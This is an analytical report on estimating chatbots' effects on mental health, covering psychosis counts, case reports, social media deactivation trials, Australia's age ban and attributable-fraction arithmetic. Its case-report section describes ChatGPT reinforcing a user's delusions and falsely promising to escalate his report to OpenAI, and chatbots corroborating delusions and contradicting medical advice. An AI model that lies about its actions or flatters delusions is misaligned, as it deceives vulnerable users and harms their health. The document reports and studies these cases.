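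Individual clinicians have also given counts. In the Becker's Behavioral Health article *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a forensic psychiatrist in California said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 violent-felony defendants she evaluated in a year. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, while the whole medical center's records yielded only 28 such patients over more than three years. Either this psychologist sees an unusual number of these patients or the records missed many cases elsewhere in the center.

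| Source | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active that week | 1 week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | About 1.5 million Claude conversations | 1 week | 0.08% |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
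| Aarhus University, any harm | 38 patients with possible harm of any kind | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
| Aarhus University, delusions | 11 patients with delusions | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.02% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 77 people reported by friends, relatives or colleagues | About 623,400 close contacts | About a year | 0.012% |
| Becker's Behavioral Health | 2 people with delusions that a chatbot intensified | About 30 people charged with violent felonies | 1 year | 7% |

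Averaging the last column would be meaningless. No two sources use the same numerator and denominator, and none of the denominators is the number of people who used a chatbot over a year.

### New illness, worse illness and delusions about AI

"AI psychosis" can describe a healthy person who becomes psychotic, a person with schizophrenia who gets worse, or a person who would have been just as ill anyway but whose delusions happen to be about ChatGPT. A forecast has to count the whole episode for new illness, but only the added severity or duration for worsened illness. It should count nothing for delusions that merely feature AI, since people with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television.

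Among the 28 Vanderbilt patients with recorded chatbot use, Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 and as a "catalyst" for new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. AI had become the object of the delusions in six, and one patient fitted no category. A separate group of 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Counting every match in a search of the records for psychosis and AI would have given 73 patients, of whom only three are candidates for new illness caused by a chatbot.

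A first psychotic episode is often not a person's first psychiatric problem, so 17 of the 28 patients could be in a first episode even though only three counted as previously healthy. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. Many had probably been treated for depression or anxiety, or had early symptoms before the chatbot became involved.

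Alexander's survey shows a similar pattern. Respondents clearly described 60 cases that seemed to fit. Of these, 19 involved someone with an earlier psychotic or bipolar illness, and another 19 involved other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. The remaining six people had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factors. Counting only these six, Alexander estimated a rate of one in 100,000 a year.

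Even the six cases could be coincidences. If 30 people per 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, about 190 of the respondents' 623,400 contacts would have had one even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those 190 would have been using ChatGPT, and some would have talked to it about what was happening to them. If friends blamed the chatbot in only 3% of the 190 cases, that would account for all six.

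The burden also depends on timing. If a chatbot triggers schizophrenia in someone who would have developed it six months later, the attributable burden is six months of illness rather than a lifetime. Researchers can't tell from hospital records whether the person would otherwise have stayed well.

### What case reports can add

Unlike the counts above, a detailed case can show how a chatbot might make someone worse. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe over about a month that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI. A researcher can use a log like this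 to see who introduced an idea first, how the chatbot responded to doubts, and whether the user was losing sleep, but not how Brooks would have spent the month without ChatGPT.

Published medical cases often have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on the mania, but the chatbot may have worsened or prolonged it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis and was taking medication when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His symptoms had improved little by then, and either the chatbot use or the lack of improvement could have contributed to the other.

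A chat log doesn't always establish the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions and hallucinations, whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. The messages came before the hospital visit, but the girl arrived with a fever, a racing heart, confusion and a week without sleep, any of which could point to a physical cause.

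Cases can also show what the counts miss. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. A search of her therapist's notes or a survey of her friends would probably have found no sign of these thoughts. We can't tell from her case whether ChatGPT made things worse, made no difference, or replaced a person she would otherwise have told.

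Case reports cannot provide a rate, and with more than a billion chatbot users, some reported cases are certain to be coincidences. At 30 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, 1.2 billion users would have about 360,000 first episodes annually even if chatbots had no effect. If one in a thousand of those episodes produced a striking chat log, there would be 360 such cases a year. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. That should clarify whether symptoms or heavy use tends to come first. Estimating a rate would still require data on people who use chatbots just as heavily and don't become ill.

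### What lawsuits can add

By February 2026, a court had brought together several mental health cases about ChatGPT in one California proceeding, and lawyers had said they would file more. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed because it depends on publicity, the law and whether a family finds the chat log. Lawsuits also provide no count of the people helped, such as those a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line.

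Forecasts estimate how many people chatbots will harm, whereas civil courts usually decide whether the defendant more likely than not caused one person's injury. Suppose chatbots raise the risk of some outcome by 10% among their users. Of every 110 cases, 100 would have happened anyway, so on statistics alone each plaintiff has about a 9% chance of being one of the extra ten. All 110 could lose in court even though chatbots had harmed ten of them. A plaintiff with a damning chat log could also win, but the verdict would give almost no evidence of whether there were ten other cases or ten thousand.

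Lawsuits and investigations are more useful for the documents they can force companies to hand over. Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). OpenAI presumably has, or could work out, the detector's error rates and the number of weeks in which a typical flagged user is flagged, and both would improve a forecast. But companies often settle, and courts can seal such documents.

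### Starting estimates for psychosis and suicide

For new psychosis, Alexander's six cases are the least bad starting point. They amount to about 1 per 100,000 contacts a year, and with so few cases, chance alone gives a range from about 0.4 to 2. If half the contacts used chatbots, the rate among users was about 2 per 100,000. Halving that to allow for coincidences gives a central estimate of 1 extra case per 100,000 users a year. A reasonable range is from zero, if all six were coincidences, to about 5, if friends missed most cases. The three "catalyst" patients at Vanderbilt amount to about 0.4 per 100,000 patients a year. That is within the range, but it comes from a more vulnerable group and is probably an undercount.

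For worsened illness, the same steps give a central estimate of about 6 cases per 100,000 users a year, based on the 38 people in Alexander's survey who had an earlier psychotic illness or other risk factors. The range should run from zero to perhaps 30, since friends may not notice when someone who is already ill gets somewhat worse.

In a country with 100 million adult users, the central estimates would mean 1,000 extra people with new psychosis each year and 6,000 whose illness got worse. About 30,000 people would have a first episode that year regardless of chatbots. If a new episode lasts six months on average and worsening prolongs an episode by two months, the new cases add 500 person-years of psychosis and the worsened ones add 1,000. Most of the burden could therefore fall on people who were already ill or at risk, even though new psychosis in healthy people gets more attention.

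The evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of how often chatbots cause or prevent suicide. The finding that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning helps estimate how many people a chatbot could affect, but not how often it changes what they do next, or in which direction. If chatbots raised or lowered the risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000 for each of 10 million such users a year, there would be 100 more or 100 fewer deaths. No existing study could detect a change that small. A forecaster can calculate what different assumptions would imply, but should keep the results out of the central estimate.

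## Learning from forecasts about social media

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have checked a long-range forecast of their effects. But researchers have spent almost thirty years making claims about how the internet, Facebook and smartphones affect mental health, and forecasters can now check many of those claims against later evidence. These technologies form a *reference class*, a set of similar earlier cases that a forecaster can use to set a starting estimate before looking at chatbots themselves.

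### How the internet paradox faded

In 1995 and 1996, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and feel lonelier and more depressed, even though they used it mainly to communicate. According to a book published by ABC-CLIO, the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page as "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

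*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002) followed up 208 participants two or three years after the families went online and found that the negative effects had dissipated. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compared the results outcome by outcome. Heavier use was at first associated with smaller local and distant social circles, less family communication, and more stress, depression and loneliness. Only the association with stress lasted, and in the later period heavier use was associated with falling depressive symptoms.

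A reader of the 1998 paper who gave each of the six associations an 80% chance of lasting would have had an average Brier score of 0.54, because only one lasted. That is more than twice the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance, and lower scores are better. The six outcomes are related, so this is closer to one bad forecast than to six.

The internet had changed in the meantime. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled, so participants who had known hardly anyone online could now email family and old friends. The participants may have changed too, as the novelty wore off and they learned what the internet was useful for. They had also started with unusually strong social ties, so they had more to lose than most people. And something other than the internet may have caused some of the original harm, because participants chose how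 much to use it and the study had no comparison group without it.

Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following the same people can't separate a change in the users from a change in the internet. They think a change in the internet is more likely, because a new sample did well from the start. Among the 446 people in that sample, whom they followed from 1998 to 1999, heavier internet use was associated with larger social circles, more face-to-face contact and better moods, but again with more stress.

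The team had planned this second study as a randomised trial. They offered free internet service to half of the households that had just bought a computer, but within six months 84% of the other half had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those with the free service. Because the gap was only ten percentage points, the comparison would show any effect of the internet at a tenth of its real size, and detecting it would take about 100 times as many people. Anyone who now tries to recruit a long-term comparison group that doesn't use chatbots will have a similar problem.

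The second study also found that extraverts became less lonely with more internet use, while introverts became lonelier. Kiesler and colleagues call this "rich get richer", as opposed to "social compensation", in which people with the fewest friends gain the most. Estimates of chatbots' benefits for isolated people depend on something like social compensation, so this result is a reason for caution about them. It may not apply to chatbots, though, because a chatbot always replies, whereas an introvert who joined a chat room in 1998 had to make conversation with strangers.

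A forecaster in 1998 who multiplied the first-year harm by the number of people expected online in 2005 would have assumed that later users would respond as the first ones had and that the internet wouldn't change. Both assumptions are just as doubtful for chatbots. Harm also doesn't always fade with time. In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, people with the oldest accounts seemed to gain the most from stopping.

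### Twenge, Haidt and their critics

In *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), the psychologist Jean Twenge argued that American teenagers' behaviour and feelings had shifted abruptly around 2012, when the share of Americans with a smartphone passed one half. She described the generation as on the brink of the worst mental health crisis in decades. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He claims that between 2010 and 2015 a childhood based on phones replaced one based on play, and that this change caused a rise in anxiety and depression across several countries by reducing children's sleep, attention and time with friends.

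The strongest parts of their case are the timing and the larger rise among girls, who use social media more. But many things changed after 2010, and critics doubted that the link between screens and distress was strong enough to explain the trend. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways, so that the result wouldn't depend on any single choice of method. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and its association with wellbeing was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

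Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied that combining girls with boys, and social media with television, had weakened the association. They also objected, rightly, to using "variation explained" as a measure of importance. Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one standard deviation (SD) above average would have wellbeing about 0.06 SD below average. That difference would be large enough to matter in a population of millions if the use caused it, but the correlation doesn't establish that it did.

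The psychologist Candice Odgers questioned the evidence for causation in a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*. She wrote that when studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a 2023 report by a National Academies committee, concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The committee was judging whether anyone had demonstrated an effect, so a forecaster can't treat its conclusion as an estimate of zero effect. The report also described ways that social media could harm or help individual teenagers.

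### Which claims had an outcome and a date

Hardly anyone in the debate over social media and mental health made a prediction that others could score. Twenge wrote of a "crisis" but gave no threshold or deadline. Orben and Przybylski, Odgers, and the National Academies committee assessed existing evidence and did not forecast any rate.

Haidt came closest to making a forecast that could be scored. The book proposes no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. Haidt expects that if most parents and schools in a community adopt all four, it will see substantial improvements in adolescent mental health within two years. This forecast has a deadline but doesn't define "substantial". A scorable version would name a questionnaire, a minimum improvement such as 0.1 SD, and similar communities that had adopted none of the four for comparison.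 Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* credits Haidt with prompting action but notes that the overwhelming majority of children still get phones before 14, so few places are likely to meet Haidt's conditions.

At first, the trend matched the warning in Twenge's article. Every two years, the CDC asks American high school students whether they have felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. The share who said yes was 28% in 2011, 31% in 2017, 37% in 2019 and 42% in 2021. It then fell to 40% in 2023 (Langreo, 2024, *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement*). It fell again by 2025 but was still higher than in 2015 (CDC, 2026, *Youth Health in Focus*). Critics think the CDC left important data out of its 2026 report (Wise, 2026, *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing*).

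A forecaster who extended the trend since 2011 would have been wrong in both directions. In 2017, they would have predicted 33% for 2021, which was nine percentage points too low, and in 2021 they would have predicted 45% for 2023, which was five points too high.

The federal survey on drug use and health can't be used to settle the argument about the 2010s. Its estimates of teenage depression have fallen since 2021, and the share of teenagers with serious thoughts of suicide fell by three percentage points to 10% by 2024, as K-12 Dive reported. But the trend starts in 2021, according to KFF's *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders*. SAMHSA changed how it runs the survey and has cautioned against comparisons with earlier results, CBS News reported. Anyone who had chosen this survey in 2017 to score a ten-year forecast could not have reliably compared results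 from 2021 on with the 2017 baseline.

The recent fall in distress counts against the claim that social media was driving distress ever higher, because teenagers stayed online. The Pew Research Center found that 46% of them were online "almost constantly" in both 2022 and 2024. The fall counts less strongly against the claim that social media raised distress to a higher level and has kept it there. The pandemic could have added a temporary peak on top of that level, and distress would have fallen when the peak ended even if social media was doing as much harm as before.

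### What the causal studies found

Four estimates come from designs that deal with self-selection. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues randomly chose about a third of their American participants and paid them to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, less than the correlation between Facebook use and wellbeing would have suggested. People gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They also used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

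*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version of the experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics and could enforce the deactivation itself. About a quarter of participants could earn $150 by staying off for six weeks, while the rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week. Everyone then rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

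Emotional state improved by 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes in the study. The average change across the questions was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The improvement was 22% of the average effect of a psychological intervention such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy for Facebook, and 15% for Instagram. It was largest for happiness, while the effect on anxiety was too small to distinguish from zero on either platform.

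Leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but people spent about three-quarters of that time on other phone apps. People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. The Instagram result therefore measures the effect of Instagram compared with a mixture of other apps such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. It provides little evidence about the effect of time on a phone compared with time off it.

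Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, whereas the effect of leaving Facebook was larger among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings. No one under 18 took part, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study. The sample was weighted to resemble the platforms' users, but people willing to leave for $25 a week may differ from other users in ways that weights can't correct.

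In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied Facebook's expansion across American colleges, which began in 2004 and happened in stages. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This comparison cancels out trends that affected both groups equally, such as growing anxiety about the job market. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the results suggested that the most likely reason was students comparing themselves unfavourably with other students.

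| Study | Comparison | Estimated harm from using the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook trial, 2018 midterms | Four weeks off, or normal use | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook trial, 2020 election | Six weeks off, or one | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram trial, 2020 election | Six weeks off, or one | 0.041 SD |
| Facebook's spread across colleges | Colleges with Facebook, or still waiting | 0.085 SD |

These four estimates are fairly similar, even though the studies cover students and adults, Facebook before it had a news feed and Facebook during an election campaign, and people leaving a platform as well as people getting it for the first time. Correlational findings are far less consistent, and discounting them all by a standard amount won't correct them. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions.

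### When everyone uses the platform

In a deactivation trial, a participant leaves a platform while nearly all their friends stay. The trial measures the effect of one person's use with everyone else's held constant, but when a whole school joins a platform, each pupil is also affected by what the others do. Party invitations may move online, so a pupil without an account misses them. If classmates spend lunch on their phones, a pupil who deactivates an account still has nobody to talk to.

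The size of the error depends on both effects. Suppose 80% of a school's pupils use a platform. Let *a* be the effect of a pupil's own use, and *b* the effect on each pupil if everyone else used it. If the second effect is proportional to the share of pupils who use the platform, the average effect is 0.8 × (*a* + *b*), but a trial of individuals measures only *a*. The numbers below are invented.

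| Effect of own use (*a*) | Effect if everyone else uses it (*b*) | What a trial finds | Average effect on the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD worse | None | 0.05 SD worse | 0.04 SD worse |
| 0.05 SD worse | 0.10 SD worse | 0.05 SD worse | 0.12 SD worse |
| 0.05 SD better | 0.15 SD worse | 0.05 SD better | 0.08 SD worse |
| 0.05 SD worse | 0.10 SD better | 0.05 SD worse | 0.04 SD better |

In the third row, any pupil who quits alone feels worse, so the platform looks beneficial, yet the school would be happier if nobody had it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found signs of such a trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). College students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.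 Those sums measure students' preferences, not their mental health. The fourth row resembles one explanation for why the internet paradox faded, which is that being online became more rewarding as friends and relatives joined.

The college study captures some of these effects because Facebook reached a whole campus at once. Its estimate of 0.085 SD is a little larger than the 0.060 SD from the 2020 election trial, but students in 2004 and adults in 2020 differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to network effects. The college study misses anything that affected students at every college equally, such as a change in the national culture.

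Young American adults' scores on a distress questionnaire worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, according to Allcott and colleagues. In their trial, the effect of Instagram on people aged 18 to 24 was 0.06 SD, or about 17% of that decline. To explain half of the decline, social media would need an effect about three times as large, and Haidt's account relies on network effects to help make up the difference. An effect that large is possible, since most young people use several platforms and the trial removed only one. But nobody has measured the missing two-thirds, and Allcott and colleagues warn against using their result to work out social media's share of the national trend.

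For chatbots, the equivalent of *b* is mostly the company people lose when their friends ask a chatbot instead of them. It could be smaller than for social media, because not having ChatGPT doesn't leave anyone out of social events.

### Australia removes accounts from under-16s

A study of a national ban could, in principle, measure both effects at once. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026) reports no change in the children's wellbeing, psychological distress, self-esteem or sleep.

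The ban had barely taken effect for these children. According to eSafety, the share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using social media daily fell only from about 61% to 58%. About half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked their age.

The survey could not have shown that losing an account was good for children, even if it was. If each child who lost one felt 0.1 SD better, a drop of ten percentage points in ownership would improve the sample's average wellbeing by 0.01 SD. With 803 children and eSafety's strict significance threshold, the smallest average change the survey had a good chance of detecting was probably around 0.1 SD, ten times as large. The survey also had no comparison group, and its first round continued into the start of the summer holidays.

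*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The older group is a rough comparison, since the law doesn't cover them. If use would otherwise have risen at 14 and 15 too, the ban reduced it by more than the slight fall suggests.

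Before the ban, 43.8% of the children in eSafety's survey expected it to affect them badly and 19.3% expected it to do them good. Three months later, 19.9% reported a bad effect, 11.5% a good effect and 65.4% no effect. The children had probably assumed that the ban would keep them off social media. Forecasts about chatbot regulation could be wrong for the same reason if forecasters assume that exposure changes on the date a law takes effect.

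Surveys that ask families directly about mental health benefits have produced much more favourable results. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) announced that a majority of Australian parents and children reported positive outcomes for children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts. These responses are opinions about the ban's effects, so enthusiasm for the policy can influence them more easily than it can influence eSafety's comparison of the same children's answers before and after the ban.

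None of this counts for or against Haidt's forecast yet, because the age limit is only one of the four reforms and platforms have enforced it weakly. eSafety plans another survey for November and December 2027, about two years after the ban began. If platforms enforce the age limit properly before then, that survey will be a much better test.

### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

Chatbots have spread even faster than social media, so careful evidence will probably arrive late again. The college study appeared 18 years after Facebook launched. With the same delay, the equivalent study of ChatGPT would appear in 2040, and forecasters would still have to rely on short trials and correlations until then.

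Social media and chatbot companies also have similar reasons to keep people coming back. A social media company earns more from advertising when people scroll for longer, and a chatbot company is more likely to keep a subscriber who talks to its product every day. These incentives don't guarantee harm, but they make it unsafe to assume that a company will remove a feature because it is bad for some users. People also choose how much they use either product, so reverse causation is a problem in studying both.

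Social media is a weaker guide to how chatbots might cause harm. Braghieri and colleagues found evidence that Facebook harmed students partly by leading them to compare themselves with other students. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't show users their classmates' photographs or likes, so forecasters shouldn't carry that part of Facebook's harm over to chatbots. But chatbots may do harm in ways that the social media trials never tested, such as by answering users' worries with flattering agreement at any hour.

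Some people use chatbots to treat their depression, and trials have found that this can help. Few people use Instagram for that purpose. The range of forecast effects for chatbots should therefore extend further towards benefit than the range for social media.

Chatbots also change faster than social media platforms. Facebook's effects looked roughly similar in 2004 and 2020 despite sixteen years of redesign, which is mildly reassuring for anyone using old estimates. But new chatbot models have become measurably warmer from one year to the next, and a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so the version tested in a trial may no longer exist when researchers publish the results.

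### A starting range for average effects

The four causal estimates average 0.07 SD of harm. The two from the 2020 election are lower and come from by far the largest trials, so 0.06 SD is a fair summary for social media. Home internet also belongs in the reference class, and after its first years its estimated effect was close to zero or slightly favourable.

Without looking at any chatbot studies, it is hard to say whether chatbots are more like social media or home internet. If the two are equally likely, the central estimate is 0.03 SD of harm, halfway between 0.06 SD for social media and zero for home internet. Uncertainty about which comparison fits has a standard deviation of 0.03 SD. Products, users and questionnaires also differ within each case, and 0.04 SD seems a reasonable allowance for that. Together these give a standard deviation of 0.05 SD (the square root of 0.03² + 0.04²)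 and a 95% range from about 0.07 SD of benefit to 0.13 SD of harm.

The even chance that chatbots will resemble social media is a judgement, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Raising it to 75% would put the centre at 0.045 SD, and lowering it to 25% would put it at 0.015 SD, both well inside the range. The upper end of the range is about twice the Facebook effect, which allows for network effects as large as the effect of a person's own use, but not for the much larger ones that Haidt's account would need.

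This range is for the average emotional state of adults who use a chatbot regularly for some months, and it is a starting point that forecasters can revise using results from the chatbot trials. It does not cover psychosis or suicide, which no deactivation trial was large enough to study. For teenagers, a range twice as wide would be safer, because the youngest people in any of the four studies were college students.

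## Combining the estimates into a population figure

The estimates so far are effects on an average user or rates per 100,000 users. Converting them into a number of people takes simple arithmetic, but the assumptions behind it can double or halve the result.

The example used throughout is an invented country, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast. It has 260 million adults, about as many as the United States, and 10% of them (26 million) regularly talk to a chatbot about personal matters. Depression scores follow a bell curve, and without chatbots 10% of adults would score above the cut-off for probable depression. Chatbots make the 26 million users' scores 0.05 SD worse. The share of users is close to the 10.3% of American adults who used AI daily, for any purpose, in the survey by Perlis and colleagues. The 0.05 SD shift is somewhat pessimistic, but well within the range consistent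 with the trials.

### From a small shift to extra cases

On a bell curve, 10% of people score more than 1.28 SD above the average. If a whole group's scores rise by 0.05 SD, the cut-off is only 1.23 SD above the group's new average, and 10.9% of the group is now beyond it. The number of extra cases is:

*N* × *p* × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

*N* is the number of adults, *p* is the share exposed, *b*₀ is the share of exposed people who would be above the cut-off without chatbots, and *b*₁ is the share above it with chatbots. If *z* is the distance from the original average to the cut-off and *d* is the shift, both in SD, then *b*₁ = 1 − Φ(*z* − *d*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The example gives 260 million × 0.10 × (0.10906 − 0.10), or about 235,000 extra cases.

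| Shift among the 26 million | Share of them above the cut-off | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD worse | 10.9% | 235,000 more |
| 0.10 SD worse | 11.9% | 486,000 more |
| 0.05 SD worse, after half of it has faded | 10.4% | 116,000 more |
| 0.05 SD better | 9.2% | 221,000 fewer |

Doubling the shift slightly more than doubles the cases, because a bell curve has more people closer to the average. For the same reason, a harm creates more cases than an equal benefit prevents. A forecaster who thinks 0.05 SD of harm and 0.05 SD of benefit are equally likely should therefore expect about 7,000 extra cases on average.

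The third row counts cases at a single point in time, after the shift has partly faded. If the shift stayed at full size for six months and then halved, the year's burden would be about 176,000 person-years of probable depression, midway between the first and third rows.

*Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* describes this kind of conversion, which the psychiatrist Toshi Furukawa proposed, and notes its assumption that scores are equally spread out in both groups. Chatbots would break that assumption if they helped some people and harmed others. If half of the 26 million improved by 0.15 SD and the other half worsened by the same amount, the average wouldn't change, but there would be about 66,000 more cases.

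A rival method, by Kraemer and colleagues, needs no base rate. It converts any shift of 0.05 SD into one extra bad outcome per 35 people, or over 700,000 in the example, whereas Furukawa's method gives one per 110. *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d* (Furukawa and Leucht, 2011) checked the methods against ten trials of antipsychotic drugs with 4,278 patients, and Kraemer's agreed with the real results only 56% of the time. A forecast about a particular cut-off has to take the base rate into account.

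The assumption of a bell curve is a bigger worry. *Distributional patterns of item responses and total scores on the PHQ-9* examined 5,372 American adults and found that, except at the lowest scores, the number of people at each score fell exponentially as scores rose. If the example's scores followed that pattern and every user's score rose by the same amount, a shift of 0.05 SD would produce 133,000 extra cases. If everyone's score instead rose by 5%, the average would shift just as far, but people with worse symptoms would deteriorate more and there would be about 300,000 extra cases. A forecaster with survey data can avoid choosing a curve by adding the shift to each respondent's score and counting how many cross the cut-off, but would still have to decide whether people who are already unwell shift more.

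### The share of all cases

The *attributable fraction* is the share of all cases in the population that would not exist without the exposure. The usual formula is:

*p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

RR is the exposed group's relative risk. The numerator is the extra risk averaged over the whole population, and the denominator is the total risk, both expressed as multiples of the risk without exposure. Morton Levin introduced the formula to estimate how much lung cancer is caused by smoking, according to *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024).

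In the example, RR is 10.9% divided by 10%, or about 1.09, so the attributable fraction is 0.009/1.009, or 0.9%. This is the share of the country's 26.2 million cases made up by the 235,000 extra cases. The fraction is 1.8% for a shift of 0.10 SD and 0.4% after half of the original shift has faded. For the benefit, it is −0.9%.

When people use chatbots at several doses, each dose gets its own share and its own relative risk:

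Σ *p*ᵢ(RRᵢ − 1) / (1 + Σ *p*ᵢ(RRᵢ − 1))

The subscript *i* stands for a dose level, and Σ means adding over all levels. A dose that helps people has an RR below 1, so it lowers the total. Suppose 8% of adults are light users whose scores worsen by 0.025 SD, and 2% are heavy users whose scores worsen by 0.15 SD. The average shift among users is still 0.05 SD, and the fraction is still about 0.9%, with 243,000 extra cases. But the heavy users, a fifth of the exposed group, account for 62% of those cases. Surveys and trials must also define each dose in the same way, as Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022) stress in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*.

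Levin's formula also assumes that, without the exposure, exposed people would have had the same risk as everyone else. That is unlikely for chatbot users. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of American adults, those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support.

Suppose that 15% of the exposed group would be above the cut-off without chatbots, while the figure for all adults remains 10%. More of the users are now close to the cut-off, so a shift of 0.05 SD produces 311,000 extra cases, or 1.2% of the total. The relative risk is 1.08, and putting that into Levin's formula gives only 0.8%. An alternative by Olli Miettinen uses the share of *cases* who are exposed, *p*c, in place of the share of the population:

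*p*c × (RR − 1) / RR

With 16% of cases exposed, this gives the correct 1.2%. In Ferguson and colleagues' example, about high blood pressure, Levin's formula gives 18.4% when the true fraction is 20%. They show that the relative error grows as the exposure becomes rarer, so it is much larger with 10% of people exposed than with the 45% in their example. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of illness and death worldwide, uses Levin's formula anyway, because researchers seldom know what share of cases are exposed. For chatbots, researchers could estimate that share by surveying people with probable depression about whether they use one.

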